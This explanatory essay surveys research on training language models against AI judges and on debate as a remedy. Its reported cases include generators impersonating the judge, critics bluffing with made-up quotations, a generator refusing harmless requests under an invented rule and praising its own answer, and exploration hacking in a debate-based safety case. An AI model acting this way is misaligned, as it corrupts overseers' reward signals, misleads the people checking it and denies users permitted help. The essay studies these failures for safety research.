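A developer can use an evaluator to choose among finished drafts, which leaves the generator unchanged, or to train the generator, using the evaluator's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. When the evaluator is a model, researchers call this training reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLAIF is attractive for work without ground truth because it needs no answer key, and the trained generator may write better first drafts without a critic's help.

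Training requires a much more reliable judge than testing does, because it rewards the generator for finding the judge's errors and exploiting them repeatedly. A test measures those errors on work that was not written to exploit them.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that always fools the judge, and the judge accepts 60% of the rest. In a test, the trick lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds that an answer contains the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.6 per round, so the trick appears in half of all answers after nine rounds and in 99% after eighteen. Real training is more complicated, but any systematic error can spread in the same way. Random errors do less harm because they don't consistently favour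 one kind of answer.

As judge hacking sets in, the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls. Arcadia's experiment showed this on a small scale just by selecting among finished solutions. Someone with an answer key can see reward and accuracy diverge and stop training when accuracy peaks. A developer training a model to write research proposals sees only the reward, which can look the same whether the proposals are improving or the model is getting better at fooling the judge.

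### Training debaters to win

Early evidence that training could make debate more useful came from a reading comprehension task. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

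The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge not used in training. The correlation between their win rates under the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of the training judge. But rebuttals don't seem to explain debate's success. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

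That experiment assigned the debaters their answers, so it couldn't show whether training makes a model's own answers better. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Training worked like this:

1. The generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
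3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. Training updates the model in both roles but never changes the judge.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The generator started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

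The researchers hid the correct answers during debate training and used them only to measure its accuracy. They compared debate with training against the same judge without a critic, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
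| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Using the unrounded figures, debate closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The absolute gain is only about 2 points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

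The researchers also used the answers to choose the peak checkpoints, which a developer without an answer key couldn't do. The trend after the peaks therefore matters more. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak under debate but declined without a critic. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient also held up much longer under debate.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

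In the same study, training on only a fifth of the problems hurt performance on new problems more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. That could explain why judge hacking spreads so easily, since a model could learn habits from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use them everywhere.

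Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up judge hacking, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Debate with a critic that wasn't trained alongside the generator did no better than using no critic. This is consistent with the idea that the critic has to adapt as the generator finds new ways to fool the judge, although those trials were preliminary.

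### The critic can hack the judge too

A critic that earns 1 − r gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that, with current methods, debate training probably teaches the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

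Limiting the length of critiques is a drawback for research proposals, because a critic can point out an arithmetic error in 100 words but may need more to explain why a test would pass for the wrong reason. A funder could allow longer critiques while requiring quotations that a program can check, though none of these experiments tested that.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out missing steps, but also to raise minor objections to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Critics told to present the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

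The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The generator hacked this judge faster, but adding a critic helped. Letting the generator reply to the critique had not helped with the stronger judge, but here it helped further, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge without a reply.

With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed: it made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The generator's first answers improved anyway, so better answers are not good evidence that the debate that produced them was honest.

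The critic's skill at mathematics wasn't the main limitation. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic alone on the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. This casts some doubt on the original hope behind debate, that honesty is the easiest way to win, although the slow improvement may be partly because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

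### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with different results. Their generator became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges it beat a generator trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

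These results can both be true because the generator learns from differences in reward. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it is right 80% of the time. After the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge accepts only 30% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right 62.5% of the time. A correct solution is still much more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. That would stop if the critic caused the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

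The two experiments differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind model had more to learn, both about solving problems and about criticising solutions. It was also more capable, and training adjusted all its parameters. It isn't clear which of these differences kept the judge reliable.

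A critic that exaggerates flaws would lead the judge to turn down good proposals. That may be tolerable for a developer who wants only better first drafts, but not for a funder who also relies on the verdicts. The funder could train the generator with one evaluator and make decisions with a separate one that wasn't used in training.

### How far a judge can be fooled

Judges can differ greatly in how well they hold up when a model is trained against them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics problems against several judges, without a critic. Each judge read a solution and gave a one-word verdict. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps.

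| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training raised the judges' approval in every case without improving accuracy. The judges don't fully explain this, since rewarding correct answers brought this model no clear gain either. In the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, while training against any of the judges produced no detectable gain.

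Wang measured the depth of judge hacking by how far a judge moved towards accepting every wrong answer. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts at the start and F the share it accepts later, this is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to about 86%, which is 81% of the possible increase ((0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265)). Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share ranged from 37% to 85%, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less.

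It is less clear what determines how soon judge hacking begins. It could depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the generator. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its generator was fooled sooner, which is evidence against the gap explanation. But with only 12 combinations of judge and generator, the study couldn't formally separate the two explanations. The weakened judge in the Google DeepMind study doesn't separate them either, because weakening a judge also widens the gap.

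The answers that fooled these judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions, with no impersonation or strange formatting. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. A developer who looks only for bizarre text would miss this kind of judge hacking. In a research proposal, the equivalent might be a well-written experimental design with one missing control.

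### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Another possible way to stop debaters from exploiting a judge is to change the rules so that misleading arguments no longer benefit the debater. Prover-estimator debate does this in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it.

The experiments used questions about long texts and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A more capable model judged the final sub-claim. Training updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, in line with the theory.

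Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn, and argue that this problem is structural, not just one of scale. Their evidence supports the first point better than the second. The models were small, the debates had few levels, and the researchers never tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. A prover's failure to split a claim sensibly also doesn't show that the protocol's incentives are wrong. Still, the result suggests that the protocol's guarantees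 offer little assurance about a model that never learns to play the game properly.

### Training where nobody knows the answer

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, which let the researchers detect judge hacking. Other studies train models on creative writing, open-ended requests or research reports. Their gains look encouraging, but these studies usually measure them with another model.

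In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the critic and the generator improve in turn. The generator writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. A judge reads the request, both versions and the critique. The critic's reward depends on the judge's assessment of whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that part of the work improved. The generator then learns to write more like the revisions that a judge preferred to the original drafts, and the cycle repeats three times.

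On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 72.33 to 76.72 when it trained with a critic that was updated as the model changed. With a critic that was trained once and not updated, the score was 75.96. With a much larger critic that had no special training, it was 75.41. Adapting the critic seems to help, but most of the gain came from learning from critiques at all.

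One control shows that the critique's content matters. Before the generator was trained, revising with the trained critic's comments raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique of a different piece of writing. Bai and colleagues had found that critiques made no noticeable difference to large models' revisions, but their critic had not been trained in this way.

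The benchmark's own model evaluator produced these scores. The researchers also asked three students to compare outputs on 50 prompts. By majority vote, the students preferred the generator trained with the adapting critic on 36 prompts and the one trained with the fixed critic on 5. This is better evidence than another model's score, but it doesn't show whether the research reports were true.

The critic's incentives also differ from those in debate. It receives more reward when the revision satisfies the judge, so the critic and the generator benefit from the same judge errors, and neither is rewarded for exposing the other. This may be fine for improving a story, but it seems risky for a research proposal with an inconvenient flaw.

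Two other methods use written feedback in training:

- Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, have a model turn its assessment of each answer into general advice. A copy of the generator reads this advice, and the generator learns to imitate what the copy would write. Compared with training on a numerical score, this brought a smaller improvement on the training prompts but a larger one on new prompts, which the researchers interpret as less judge hacking.
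- Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, have the generator combine several failed attempts and their critiques into a better answer, then learn from it. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter model on five sets of open-ended tasks was 50.2, compared with 40.9 for the best alternative.

Both studies used GPT-4o to measure their gains. Huang and colleagues trained against a different model, which rules out some quirks of the training judge as the source of the gains, but not errors that the two judges share. In some of Ye and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o also gave the training feedback. A second evaluator produced similar relative results, but it was also a model.

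### A second judge may be fooled as well

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this kind of measurement can fail. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained generators against those judges, and then used the large model to score the generators' outputs.

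When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the usual judge hacking followed. The generators eventually earned nearly perfect scores from the judges they trained against, while their scores from the large model fell. A bigger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric written by the large model for each request didn't prevent it either, even though the rubric made the judge agree more closely with the large model beforehand.

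When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from the large model kept rising. The scores alone did not show that one of the generators had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and add a favourable assessment of its own answer. The researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times but could not get it to catch the strategy.

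The strategy also worked on a judge from another company. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the generator's outputs above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the generator, which has only 8 billion parameters, ahead of several much more capable models.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The reasoning judge used to train this generator scored 85.9 for agreement with the large model, and the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. Despite these similar scores, training against the two judges had very different results, and neither produced a desirable generator.

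These judges are older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a developer should still have people read the outputs throughout training. If a trick appears in 5% of outputs, reading 59 at random gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading works well for catching invented rules and impersonation, but less well for noticing a missing control, which a specialist may also overlook.

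Suppose the funder trains a generator to write proposals like the flagging team's. Each week, the funder could plant new flaws in some of the generator's latest proposals and see whether the judge still catches them. Reusing the same 100 planted flaws isn't enough, because those proposals won't reflect changes in the generator's writing. A falling catch rate would be a reason to stop training, but a steady one would be only modest reassurance, because the generator may be exploiting the judge's failure to catch a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant. A validator would give better protection wherever one exists, as it did in RLAC.

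### A safety case based on debate

Judge hacking matters most if developers rely on debate to show that a powerful system is safe. A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system won't cause serious harm in its intended setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses mainly on the risk that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

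The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. Debate provides the reward during training, and training continues while the agent is in use. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. More precisely, neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
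2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, except in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of errors low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent isn't exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably. In the Google DeepMind study, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered. This is a little encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, and the result is weak evidence about a model that resists training for reasons of its own.

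Rewards that level off are also weak evidence that the agent has learned to play well. In the Google DeepMind study, both players seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, while accuracy was still below what correct answers could achieve. Guan and Hou's models are a clearer counterexample to the first claim, because they never learned to play well.

The second claim depends on debaters being unable to win with obfuscated arguments, and on judges having no large systematic errors. None of the training experiments tested obfuscated arguments directly, but several are relevant to the assumption about judges. The safety case uses models to imitate human judges, and Liu and colleagues found that a judge can closely imitate another model's scores and still lead to badly flawed training. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out and regard good human judgement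 as one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge, and the word limit on critiques is a crude version of this.

The third claim means that the judge is under pressure for as long as the agent is in use, so it is encouraging that debate kept accuracy near its peak in the Google DeepMind study. But the study's problems stayed similar throughout, whereas a research agent would keep meeting new ones. The judge might also fail over years of use even if it held up during one training run.

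The fourth claim is about the setting, not the debate. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between updates and 1% of them are wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that all 100 errors could be part of a coordinated plan, so the developer has to show that even the most harmful set of 100 actions would be tolerable. They also count any incorrect answer as dishonest, whatever the cause. By that standard, the best debate-trained generator in the Google DeepMind study was dishonest on about a quarter of the problems, though the problems were difficult and most of the errors probably reflect limited ability.

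Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument along these lines, and the later experiments don't change that. Debate can slow judge hacking and make it less severe, but the safety case needs a limit on errors that holds when nobody can check the answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that AI researchers have mostly treated safety cases for alignment as justifications for a system that already exists, whereas engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues partly avoids this criticism because it identifies missing evidence before anyone builds the system.

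The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements. If all four claims held, an agent trained this way could help test whether the flagging carries over to new topics, but the safety case would still not cover its advice on what should count as dishonesty.
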